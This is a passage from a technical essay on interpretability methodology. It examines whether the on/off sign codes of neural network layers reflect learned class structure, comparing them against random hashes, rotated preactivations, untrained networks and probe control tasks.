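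| The same rotation after rescaling every neuron | Between preactivations of equal typical size | The neuron basis, but not the equal vote of each neuron |

The neuron basis is the set of axes, one per neuron, along which a layer's activations are normally written down.

### Hashing the layer's inputs at random

A random control for a layer of m neurons uses m random directions in the layer's input space, each paired with one neuron. Each direction's hyperplane is shifted until its bit is on for the same share of training inputs as the paired neuron. The random code then has the same length and activity rates as the layer's own code, and the inputs need no separate centring. Both codes are scored with the same clustering measure and the same probe, and a few hundred repeated draws show how much the random score varies. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every image position,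 so its random counterpart should too.

If the native code scores within the range of the random ones, the layer's hyperplanes add no benefit measurable by this score. If it scores higher, the code-level claim may still be true, because the trained weights may only have stretched the inputs along useful directions. The matched-covariance control tests for this stretching. A native score below the range suggests correlated or duplicate neurons.

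The comparison is uninformative when both codes score near the maximum, which can easily happen with thousands of bits. Shorter codes, built from random subsets of the neurons, make any difference easier to detect.

The choice of mean used to centre activations can matter more than the effect under study. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) took sign codes from the residual stream of Gemma 3-4B, a language model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Subtracting the mean over single words instead of the mean over running text changed the sign in 48.5 per cent of its dimensions. They then compared how accurately one sign-based feature and one feature from a separately trained dictionary classified documents. The sign-based feature was 5.9 percentage points less accurate with the single-word mean and 1.8 points less accurate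 with the running-text mean.

### What a random hash keeps at each length

Weir, Sedoc and Van Durme (2020), in *COD3s*, used random hyperplanes to hash 1,024-dimensional vectors from a network trained to place similar sentences close together. To measure how well the codes preserved the meaning the network had learned, they compared distances between sentences with human ratings of similarity. The cosine similarity of the continuous vectors had a rank correlation of 0.863 with the ratings.

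If a random code differs from the angles only by coin-toss noise, its correlation at b bits should be about 0.863/√(1 + k/b), where k is the noise variance of one bit divided by the variance of the angles between pairs. Setting k = 11.8 fits the 8-bit result, and the formula then predicts the correlation at the other lengths.

| Bits | Measured correlation | Predicted from the 8-bit result |
|---|---|---|
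| 8 | 0.549 | (fitted) |
| 16 | 0.652 | 0.655 |
| 32 | 0.742 | 0.738 |
| 128 | 0.828 | 0.826 |
| 256 | 0.845 | 0.844 |

The fit is very close for a formula with one free parameter. These codes track human judgements even though every hyperplane is random, because the meaning is in the angles between the activations.

By the same figures, a learned code of equal length that reproduced the cosines perfectly would improve the correlation by 0.018 at 256 bits and by 0.314 at 8 bits. To improve it more, the code would have to measure similarity in a way that agrees with people's judgments more than the cosine does.

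Learned hashes often change the measure of similarity because researchers fit them to labels. According to Wang and colleagues, random hashing is a common baseline for learned hashes. If a learned code retrieves more images of the right class than a random code of the same length, the cause may be less noise, a similarity measure fitted to the classes, or both. Applying a random hash after the fitted stretch, as in the matched-covariance control, could separate the two effects. Either effect, or both, could also explain DiffHash's small lead over the network's own ImageNet codes.

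### Rotating the preactivations

This control starts after the weights are applied. It treats the m preactivations of each input as a vector, applies the same random rotation to all the vectors, and then takes signs. The rotation preserves every length and angle, but each new coordinate mixes the preactivations of all the neurons. The sign of each coordinate, taken alone, is an ideal random-hyperplane hash bit of the preactivation vector.

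If the native code beats the random hash of the layer's inputs but only matches the rotated codes, the layer has learned a useful metric, and its signs only encode the resulting angles. This counts against the training-level claim and supports the code-level one. If the native code also beats the rotated codes, something about the individual neurons matters.

In sparse layers, a rotation can change how often the bits are on. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated with equal variance, and each is on for a tenth of inputs. Their preactivations average 1.28 standard deviations below zero, and a rotation spreads this offset unevenly over the new coordinates. About a third of the rotated bits will be on for less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of inputs, while others will be on for about half. Shifting each rotated coordinate to match a native neuron's activity rate removes this difference.

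A more serious problem is that neurons differ in scale. The angle between two preactivation vectors depends mostly on the neurons with the largest values, but a sign code weights every neuron equally. If one of 100 neurons has preactivations 30 times as large as the rest, it accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length but 1 per cent of the code. A native code can then outperform a rotated one simply because the native code ignores scale. Dividing each neuron's preactivations by their typical size before rotating gives a fairer comparison.

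### A class feature that angles barely register

The code-level claim can fail when a class depends on a small but consistent feature. Suppose each input is a unit vector of content unrelated to the class, plus one extra coordinate that is +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and that the unit vectors of any two inputs are 60 degrees apart. The cosine is then (0.5 + 0.01)/1.01 for a same-class pair and (0.5 − 0.01)/1.01 for a different-class pair, so the angles are 59.7 and 61.0 degrees.

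The random-hyperplane codes of two of these inputs differ in about 33.2 per cent of their bits if the inputs are in the same class and 33.9 per cent if they are in different classes. With 1,000 bits, each of these fractions has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, twice the difference between them. An input's code is therefore closer to that of a same-class input than to that of a different-class input only about 65 per cent of the time, and raising that to 96 per cent would take roughly 20,000 bits. But a single neuron whose weights pick out the last coordinate is on for every member of one class and off for every member of the other.

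One such neuron among 999 random ones would hardly affect a clustering score, since it only widens the gap in differing bits between same-class and different-class pairs from 0.73 to 0.82 percentage points. With 100 such neurons among 900 random ones, same-class pairs differ in about 30 per cent of bits and different-class pairs in about 40 per cent, a gap of 10.7 points.

The rotation control's result here depends on scale. If the 900 random neurons have standard normal weights and each aligned neuron has a single weight of 1, the aligned preactivations are only a tenth as large as the others. They barely affect the angles, and the rotated codes have a gap of 0.8 points. After rescaling, that gap is 7.8 points. So most of the native code's advantage came from counting small preactivations as much as large ones, and 2.9 points came from the alignment.

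A linear probe on the continuous inputs separates these classes perfectly, so the aligned neuron adds no information. A long random code also retains most of the class information. A probe that weights each bit by the component of its hyperplane's normal vector along the class coordinate classifies about 99.4 per cent of inputs correctly with 1,000 random bits, 79 per cent with 100 and 60 per cent with 10. Learning those weights would require enough labelled examples. The aligned neuron's advantage is that its single bit is enough to separate the classes, whereas the best single bit in a 1,000-bit random code would be right only about 65 per cent of the time. A probe on a long code with plenty of training data would therefore not reveal a failure of the code-level claim that a probe on one or ten bits would easily reveal.

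### Comparing pairs at the same angle

Another approach compares pairs of inputs without changing the network's codes. One can measure the angle and the Hamming fraction for many pairs, then test whether same-class pairs have closer codes than different-class pairs at the same angle. The test can sort the pairs into narrow bands of angle, or use a regression that predicts the Hamming fraction from the angle and whether the classes match. If the code-level claim is right, class should have no effect at a given angle. A class effect could come from a learned metric if the angles are between the layer's inputs, but it would have to come from the placement of individual neurons if they are between rescaled preactivations.

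Wide bands create false effects. If same-class pairs average 2 degrees lower than other pairs within a 10-degree band, an ideal hash produces a class difference of 1.1 points. A straight-line regression can also produce a false effect, because the true relation is curved for sparse codes and a class term can absorb the error. Fitting a flexible curve avoids this. Where biases are large, the regression must also include vector lengths.

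A thousand images make almost 500,000 pairs, but each image appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent and give less precise estimates than the same number of independent pairs would. Resampling whole images instead of pairs gives error bars that account for this dependence. Matching also has a limit, because same-class pairs at unusually large angles may contain mislabelled or odd images, and so differ from ordinary different-class pairs in more than class.

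Averaging over all the neurons hides a few aligned ones. A better test measures how much more often each neuron separates pairs from different classes than the angle between them predicts, then compares the largest effect with the largest one in rotated codes. Comparing maxima matters because a search through thousands of coordinates always finds some that look special. Nalagatla and colleagues scored how well the sign of a single dimension separates 50 words of one category from the whole vocabulary, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For 50 words picked at random, the 95th percentile of the best dimension's score was 0.63 to 0.65. Signs set by independent fair coin flips would give about 0.65.

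### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Long codes make linear probes very flexible. A linear probe on a 1,000-bit code has 1,001 parameters for each class, including the constant, so it can fit any labels on up to 1,001 training inputs, provided that no code is an affine combination of the others. ResNet-20's code has more than three times as many bits as CIFAR-10 has training images, so a linear probe could probably fit random labels on the whole training set, which makes its training accuracy almost useless as evidence.

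Retraining the probe on shuffled labels and scoring it on the training inputs measures how much it can memorise. On new inputs, accuracy should fall to chance, and a higher score would point to a fault such as duplicate images in the training and test sets. Because accuracy falls to chance for flexible and inflexible probes alike, a full shuffle can't show how much memorisation contributed to the accuracy on new inputs of a probe trained on the real labels.

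Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created random labels that carry over to new data. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag, which also works in new sentences.

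A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons gained only 0.1 points on the real task but scored 92.8 per cent on the control, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Making the hidden layer much smaller lowered control accuracy to 80.6 per cent and barely affected accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

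Two papers question what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" one fixed tag, although the real word can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for such a task only memorises, so the task is a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control of this kind, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy is due to the probe alone.

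Hewitt and Liang's results support that doubt. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task fell from 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer to 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. The probe was the same, so the change came from the vectors, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This length accounts for the probe as well as its mistakes, so a probe that succeeds by memorising has a longer description length. The paper argues that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe, even one that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

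For sign codes, it is useful to compare the native code with random codes of equal length under the same probe. If both reach the same control accuracy and the native code has higher real accuracy, memorisation is unlikely to explain its lead. High selectivity in the native code, without this comparison, would not test the code-level claim, because a random hash of well-separated activations would also be selective. Images don't repeat as words do, but an experimenter could give each photograph a random label and test the probe on cropped or shifted copies.

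Shuffling labels within groups can also control for a nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other signal. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. A study of sign codes could likewise shuffle the labels among inputs that activate the same number of neurons, to test whether a probe uses more than the activity rate.

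### Is the neuron basis special?

The aligned-neuron example assumes that training lines up some neurons with meaningful features. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no sign of this. They picked the test images that most strongly activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions, which are random combinations of neurons. On MNIST and ImageNet, the images for a random direction looked as closely related as those for a single neuron. The images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than individual neurons, carries the meaning.

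The evidence is rows of pictures without scores, and it covers only the strongest responses. If activations form clusters, the images farthest along almost any direction will tend to come from one or two clusters and so resemble each other. That fits the deflationary reading well, but some neurons could still match a concept much more precisely than a random direction does.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured precision using images whose individual pixels were labelled with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, it marked the image areas where the unit's response was in its top 0.5 per cent. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap between these areas and a labelled concept was more than 4 per cent of their combined area.

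They then applied a random rotation to the layer's outputs and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated outputs were just as useful for classification. A longer paper from the same project, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss in both networks tested.

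This is good evidence that the neuron basis is special in at least some trained image networks. It doesn't carry over directly to sign codes, because a sign code switches at zero instead of at the top 0.5 per cent. A unit could respond most strongly to lamps and still be on for half of all images, so its bit would be a poor indicator of lamps. Rotation also turns neurons that are usually quiet and occasionally very active into mixtures with milder extremes, which probably makes any detector based on extremes less precise.

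Aligned neurons may also matter less than they seem to. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites earlier findings that only a small fraction of neurons are highly selective for a concept, and that a network can still recognise the concept after researchers remove those neurons. The rest of the layer evidently carries the same information in a more distributed form, as the random bits did in the worked example.

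The activation function is one reason to expect activations to align with the neuron axes. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the preactivations would change what the network computes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures how activations are distributed around the basis directions that the activation function singles out, and finds that they tend to align with those directions. With other activation functions, the basis need not have one axis per neuron.

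In a transformer, nothing comparable acts on the residual stream, so its coordinates have no obvious reason to be special. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers trained from different random starts and concludes that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. In the small language model Pythia-70m, the size of the rotation matched the random prediction to within 0.1 per cent, and its eigenvalues were statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations. However, a random reordering of the axes would give nearly the same values on both measures, so these tests would probably miss meaningful axes if each model had them in its own arbitrary order. A more decisive test would check whether each axis in one model corresponds mainly to a single axis in another.

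Nalagatla and colleagues argue the opposite, that the signs of individual residual dimensions carry meaning. Across four language models and about 175 categories of words, the best single dimension scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, far above the 0.65 found by chance. A dimension that is positive for half of the vocabulary cannot score above 0.75 on their measure, so the best dimensions must be lopsided, with one sign rarer than the other, and take the rarer sign for words in the category. If the activations share a large mean, random directions would be lopsided too, and some of them would also score well if words in the same category point in similar directions. The scores show that signs carry category information, which is consistent with both readings, but they do not show that the model's own axes capture it better than rotated axes would.

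Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work, reports that a trained probe's weights had the sign expected from each dimension considered alone in 99.9 per cent of cases, and concludes that the probe needed no rotation. But if two classes differ mainly in their averages, and the data spread roughly evenly in all directions around those averages, a linear probe's weights follow the difference between the averages in any basis, so a randomly rotated copy of the data would show almost the same agreement.

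The earlier version also includes a more informative comparison between the residual stream and the hidden neurons of the layer that writes to it. If a nonlinearity makes axes meaningful, counting signs should work better on the neurons. In Qwen 3.5-4B, counting signs detected categories with an AUROC of 0.991 from 9,216 neurons and 0.983 from the 2,560 residual dimensions. In Qwen3-32B, the neurons did slightly worse, at 0.973 against 0.980, although there were five times as many neurons as residual dimensions to choose from. These neurons multiply two signals, so their signs don't correspond exactly to the gates of a ReLU layer. Even so, the neuron basis gives little visible advantage, perhaps because both scores are close to the maximum.

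Nalagatla and colleagues compared the signs with the continuous values directly on a harder task, detecting toxic text. Using the same labels, they fitted a vote over the sign bits, with one weight per bit, and a linear probe on the full activations. Across eight models, the vote reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 and the probe 0.91 to 0.95. Using only the signs lowered the scores slightly, as one would expect of a long hash. Running the same vote on the signs of randomly rotated activations would show whether the original axes contributed to its score.

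## Controlled comparisons: trained networks against untrained ones and raw inputs

A test of the training-level claim compares a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture, on the same inputs. If the untrained network shows the same class structure, training did not create it. Untrained networks show a fair amount of class structure, so the test has to measure how much more a trained network has.

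### Classifying images from random bits

Needell, Saab and Woolf (2017), in *Simple Classification using Binary Data*, recognised handwritten digits from a very simple untrained code. They subtracted the average image from every image, projected the pixels onto m random directions and kept only the signs. Their classifier counted how often each pattern of bits occurred in each class, first for single bits and then for random pairs, triples and longer combinations.

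For each pattern, a class's score is its share of the training images with that pattern, multiplied by a term that is zero when all classes are equally common among those images. In a two-class problem, if a pattern is found in 80 images of one class and 20 of the other, the term is 0.6 and the classes score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A new image goes to the class with the highest total score over all the image's patterns.

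*An iterative method for classification of binary data* (2018) illustrates why single bits may not be enough to classify a new point. Each hyperplane can leave points of both classes on the same side as the new point, even when two hyperplanes together would separate the classes. Longer combinations of bits also give more weight to close neighbours. Two images 40 degrees apart agree on 18 given bits 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent for two images 60 degrees apart, so the closer pair is 16 times as likely to share the pattern.

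With combinations of up to 18 bits and 5,000 training images per digit, the classifier got more than 90 per cent of 8,000 test images right whenever the code had at least 200 bits. In a test with two people's faces under varied lighting, 150 bits were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. Only the classifier learns from labels. The ten-digit result comes from a single random draw of directions, though with this many bits another draw would probably give a similar figure. The poor result that He and colleagues reported for untrained codes on MNIST, from networks of 40 to 60 neurons, therefore doesn't extend to random codes in general.

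Needell and colleagues prove much less than they observe. Their theorem covers only two cone-shaped classes of equal size in a plane, with the new point in the middle of its cone. If the angles within and between the cones meet certain conditions, the probability of classifying the point correctly approaches 1 as the number of bits grows.

### Separating classes without training

*The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* gives a far more general guarantee for networks with two random ReLU layers. If two finite sets of points in the unit ball are at least a distance δ apart, and the layers are wide enough and have suitable random biases, then with high probability a single hyperplane separates the two sets of outputs. The labels can be arbitrary, so the guarantee covers photographs labelled at random as well as photographs labelled correctly.

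The theorem requires very wide layers. The first layer needs a number of neurons proportional to (λ/δ)⁸, where λ is the largest bias, so halving the gap between the classes multiplies this number by at least 256. The second layer's width grows as a power of the number of points, and the exponent rises as the gap shrinks. According to the paper, this can probably be improved, since other work achieves perfect memorisation with roughly as many neurons as points. The paper also says the analysis can be adapted to neurons that output only on or off.

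A linear probe that fits the training labels on a wide trained layer is therefore no evidence that the layer learned anything. Accuracy on new inputs depends on the margin, which is the distance between the separating hyperplane and the nearest points. The theorem guarantees only a very small margin when the second layer has to be very wide.

### Scoring architectures by their untrained codes

Some researchers use codes from untrained networks to predict which architectures will train well. Mellor and colleagues introduced a score for this in *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2021). They pass a small batch of images through an untrained network and record each image's code over all the network's ReLUs. They then build a matrix whose entry for two images is the number of bits on which their codes agree. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which is large when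 the codes differ greatly.

For two images whose m-bit codes differ in a fraction h of the bits, the determinant is m²(1 − (1 − h)²), which is 0.19m² when 10 per cent of the bits differ and 0.75m² when half do. The score doesn't use labels, so it rises as much when a network separates two cats as when it separates a cat from a lorry.

*Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) reports that Mellor and colleagues' score correlates with accuracy after training, but less well on complex datasets such as ImageNet and among the most accurate architectures. The choice of images and initial weights barely affected the score. Other training-free scores, which Abdelfattah and colleagues developed for image networks, did much worse on language and speech models. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, for example in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise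 Activation Patterns* (2026).

The deflationary reading can explain this success. Depth shrinks the angles between inputs at a rate set by the architecture, so networks with low scores are those that make all images look alike before training. Jakub and Nica's finding that such networks tend to reach lower accuracy fits this explanation well.

The score also depends on network size. Doubling the number of ReLUs while leaving every Hamming fraction unchanged doubles every entry in the table, which adds 128 × ln 2, or about 89, to the score for a batch of 128 images. A comparison between architectures should therefore check whether the score predicts accuracy better than a count of neurons or weights.

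Class accuracy in untrained networks is more relevant to the training-level claim. *Trainless Model Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2021) mentions a few papers in which the architecture that did best after training often did better before training too. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* cites a 2011 study by Saxe and colleagues, in which architectures ranked closely the same with random weights as they did after training. So if one architecture's codes cluster better than another's, training may not be the reason.

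### Raw inputs, untrained twins and matched weights

The raw-input baseline applies the same clustering score or probe to a random-hyperplane hash of the centred inputs, with as many bits as the network's code. This baseline involves neither the architecture nor the training. The untrained twin adds the architecture, with its weights as initialised. The architecture therefore accounts for the difference between the raw inputs and the twin, and training accounts for the difference between the twin and the trained network.

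Raw inputs explain much more of the accuracy on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, nearest neighbours on raw pixels classify about 97 per cent of digits correctly. Srivastava and colleagues obtained 98.4 per cent from trained codes, which leaves little for training to explain. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on raw pixels reach only about 35 to 40 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent from the trained codes, so the pixels alone can't account for that result. The architecture may account for some of the gap, since even random convolutions respond to local patterns wherever they occur, but it would have to account for all of the roughly 50 points if training added nothing.

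The untrained twin should be run with several random seeds, because angles in narrow, deep networks vary a lot from one draw of weights to another. If the developers saved a network's initial weights, they make an especially good twin, because the comparison then shows what training changed.

Random weights drawn with the trained covariance keep the way a layer learned to stretch its inputs but not the learned position of each hyperplane, so this control removes only part of what training did. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) models whole trained networks this way. With Gaussian weights, the covariances completely determine the network's output. The learned features are the main directions of each covariance matrix, and individual neurons' weights are random. If real networks fit this model, every layer is a learned metric followed by a random hash, and only the training-level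 claim fails.

No one needs to estimate a covariance matrix to run this control on a single layer. Take the m trained weight vectors, multiply each by its own standard normal sample g, and add them up:

w′ = (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_m w_m)/√m.

Over random draws of the g's, w′ has mean zero and the covariance of the trained weights (taken around zero). Its preactivation for an input x is

w′·x = (g₁(w₁·x) + … + g_m(w_m·x))/√m,

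which is a random projection of the layer's trained preactivations. Drawing weights with the trained covariance is therefore the same as hashing the preactivation vectors at random. Biases fit in as weights on an extra input that always equals 1.

As with rotated preactivations, the experimenter should rescale the neurons before drawing the new weights, and if a trained code beats the twin but only matches this control, its class structure comes from a learned metric.

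Redrawing several layers at once is harder. Once the first layer has new weights, each of its neurons responds to something different from the trained neuron in the same position, so the second layer's covariance no longer matches its inputs. The experimenter can rotate the new activations to align with the trained ones as closely as possible, or redraw one layer at a time and leave the layers below it unchanged.

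### Why an untrained twin can be too weak

Clustering better than an untrained twin at the same depth is weak evidence that a network has learned, because random ReLU layers shrink the difference between same-class and different-class angles. A network whose eight layers each passed their input on unchanged would have learned nothing about classes, but its last layer would probably cluster better than the last layer of a random ReLU network. A trained layer should also beat the raw inputs and the twin's best layer. Centring the twin's activations at each layer removes much of the shrinkage, and a longer code compensates for the rest.

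Differences in activity rate also distort the comparison. Random neurons without biases are on for about half of all centred inputs, while trained neurons are often on for far fewer. This lowers Hamming distances, so same-class codes would seem to have moved much closer together during training even if no angle had changed.

After pairing the neurons of the trained layer and its untrained twin by how often they are on, one can match their rates by shifting the twin's thresholds. The same adjustment works for a random hash. Shifting the thresholds only when reading the code leaves the rest of the twin unchanged. If the biases inside the network are shifted instead, the inputs to later layers change, so the shifts have to be made one layer at a time, starting with the first.

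The scale of the weights matters because it determines how much the biases affect the result. It matters even more in networks with a residual stream. If the initial weights are small, the layers add little to the stream, so it stays close to the input even in a deep network. Training usually changes how much the layers add relative to the input. Redrawing every weight matrix at random with the mean and variance of the trained one keeps the scale but discards everything else that training did. Permuting the trained weights within each layer does the same and also keeps any extreme values.

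Many image networks also normalise their activations with averages collected during training. An untrained twin has only placeholders for these averages, so its activations can shrink or drift from layer to layer. This may be why the untrained InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues tested gave the same output for different images. Running the training images through the twin to collect real averages, without changing any weights, would fix the problem.

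### Adjusting for the similarity of the inputs

Two networks can also look alike because they received the same images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* how this can mislead comparisons that use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of how similarly two networks represent a dataset. For each network, CKA makes a table of the similarity between every pair of images. It then centres both tables and computes the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector. A value of 1 means that the centred tables are proportional.

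The CKA on 20 CIFAR-10 images was 0.99 between the first layers of two randomised networks, but only 0.95 between those of a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. Images with similar pixels had similar activations in all four networks, and this shared pattern dominated the CKA.

The adjustment is a linear regression. Let K be the table of similarities in a layer and K⁰ the same table for the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues subtract the part of K that the inputs predict:

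dK = K − αK⁰,

where α is the number that makes the sum of the squared entries of dK as small as possible. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries in K and K⁰, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K⁰. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, so they remove any that the subtraction creates and rescale the result. With this adjustment, the similarity fell to 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect.

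They then tested whether the adjusted measure could detect related networks. They compared 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of randomised networks. They randomised networks by adding large random noise to the ImageNet weights or permuting them. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of pairs detected against noised networks, followed by the percentage detected against permuted ones. The last column uses a variant that subtracts what the previous layer predicts instead of what the raw inputs predict.

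| Block of the network | CKA | Adjusted for inputs | Adjusted for previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 2 | 94, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 3 | 0, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 0, 28 | 100, 100 | 42, 100 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 78 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 18, 12 |

The adjustment helps most in blocks 3 and 4 and hardly at all after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different kinds of object may really differ in their deep layers, leaving little similarity to detect. They also concede that a linear adjustment may fail after many nonlinear layers. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities partly avoids this problem, but it discards whatever the earlier layers had learned. They also made their randomised networks by altering a trained one rather than initialising new ones,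 so the figures don't measure how an ordinary untrained network with the same architecture would compare.

CKA and its adjustment apply to sign codes without changes, because with bits of +1 and −1, the per-bit similarity of two codes is 1 − 2h, where h is the Hamming fraction. Within one network, the equivalent is to compare same-class and different-class pairs whose raw inputs are separated by the same angle.

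A regression for this purpose should use angles rather than cosines. An ideal hash gives Hamming fractions of 22.2, 33.3 and 44.4 per cent for inputs 40, 60 and 80 degrees apart. A linear function of the cosine that fits the first and last values predicts 32.2 per cent for the middle one. This error of 1.1 points is small, but it would look statistically significant in a code with tens of thousands of bits. The regression also needs a constant term, since Hamming distances depend on activity rates.

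A better method is to predict each pair's Hamming distance from its average distance in several untrained twins, which accounts for the convolutions and the shrinking angles as well as the pixels. Suppose same-class images average 50 degrees apart and different-class images average 60. An ideal hash would produce a gap of 5.6 percentage points between the classes. If the trained code, with matched activity rates, has a gap of 15 points, the remaining 9.4 points would be attributable to training.

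Fitting the slope, as Cui and colleagues do, gives a more cautious answer. A network that doubled every difference between Hamming distances, regardless of class, would show no residual class effect, which is reasonable because it would not be treating classes specially. But where classes and pixel similarity largely coincide, as they do for digits, the regression also removes some of what the network learned about classes. A positive result after the adjustment is therefore more informative than a negative one.

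### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Language-model researchers have recently met the same problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has a latent, a detector that switches on when a weighted sum of the activations is large enough. Researchers often judge latents by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes the text that switches a latent on, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be on.

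Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, and another had the weights from before training. Two more had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones; one kept the trained token vectors and the other replaced them. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

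In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. On several measures, random versions with weights matched in scale to the trained model's were closer to it than the version with its initial weights. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights. That possibility is a good reason to include a scale-matched random version in any such comparison.

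The noise control suggests that the high scores come from consistent token vectors. A random transformer gives each token its own fixed vector, and random layers preserve much of the difference between these vectors. A latent can then detect a single token, such as "papers" or "trainers", which a language model can easily describe. The control uses fresh noise each time, so a latent has nothing consistent to detect.

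Heap and colleagues found a clear difference between the trained and random models that the average interpretability score did not show. For each latent, they computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to a variety of tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

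The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that rare words correspond to meaning in a way that chess positions don't. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare or easy to see in the input.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead and kept the transformer trained, so their experiment matches the code-level claim more closely. In their main result, partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single latent.

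Those figures come mainly from a version whose dictionary directions start out random but can move up to 37 degrees during training. That is far enough that I would not call the dictionary random in the sense that matters for a hash. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given target, and turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises this to about 0.6.

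A stricter version fixes the detectors' directions at random and trains only their thresholds and the dictionary. Its latents most closely resemble sign-code bits, but it does noticeably worse than a trained autoencoder. At comparable settings it explained 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 85 per cent for the trained autoencoder. Its best single latent predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70. Guessing gives 0.50, so the random detectors lost a quarter of the accuracy above chance. About 30 per cent of their latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Even so, random directions could only match concepts this well because the trained activations already separated the concepts.

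Neither study's results transfer directly to sign codes. An autoencoder learns from the activations even when the transformer is random, whereas a sign code needs no further fitting. The autoencoder's latents are also much sparser than a sign code, with 32 of about 262,000 active at a time for the largest Pythia model. Unlike tokens, photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a random image network has no equivalent of the single-token latent.

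The entropy measure suggests a useful test for codes. One can group inputs by Hamming distance at each layer and measure how varied the raw inputs in each group are, by counting distinct tokens for text or measuring angles between pixel vectors for images. In an untrained network, the groups should consist of near-copies at every depth. If training creates class structure, groups in deeper layers should increasingly contain inputs of the same class that look nothing alike, as in the GPT-2 cluster of different words for patients.

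## Interventions: replacing the on/off pattern

Clustering scores and probes measure whether a sign code contains class information. They cannot show whether the network uses it, because later layers also receive the sizes of the activations. Changing the neurons' on/off gates and observing the output is a more direct test. A ReLU neuron's output is its preactivation multiplied by a gate of 0 or 1, so an experimenter can keep the preactivation and substitute a gate from another source.

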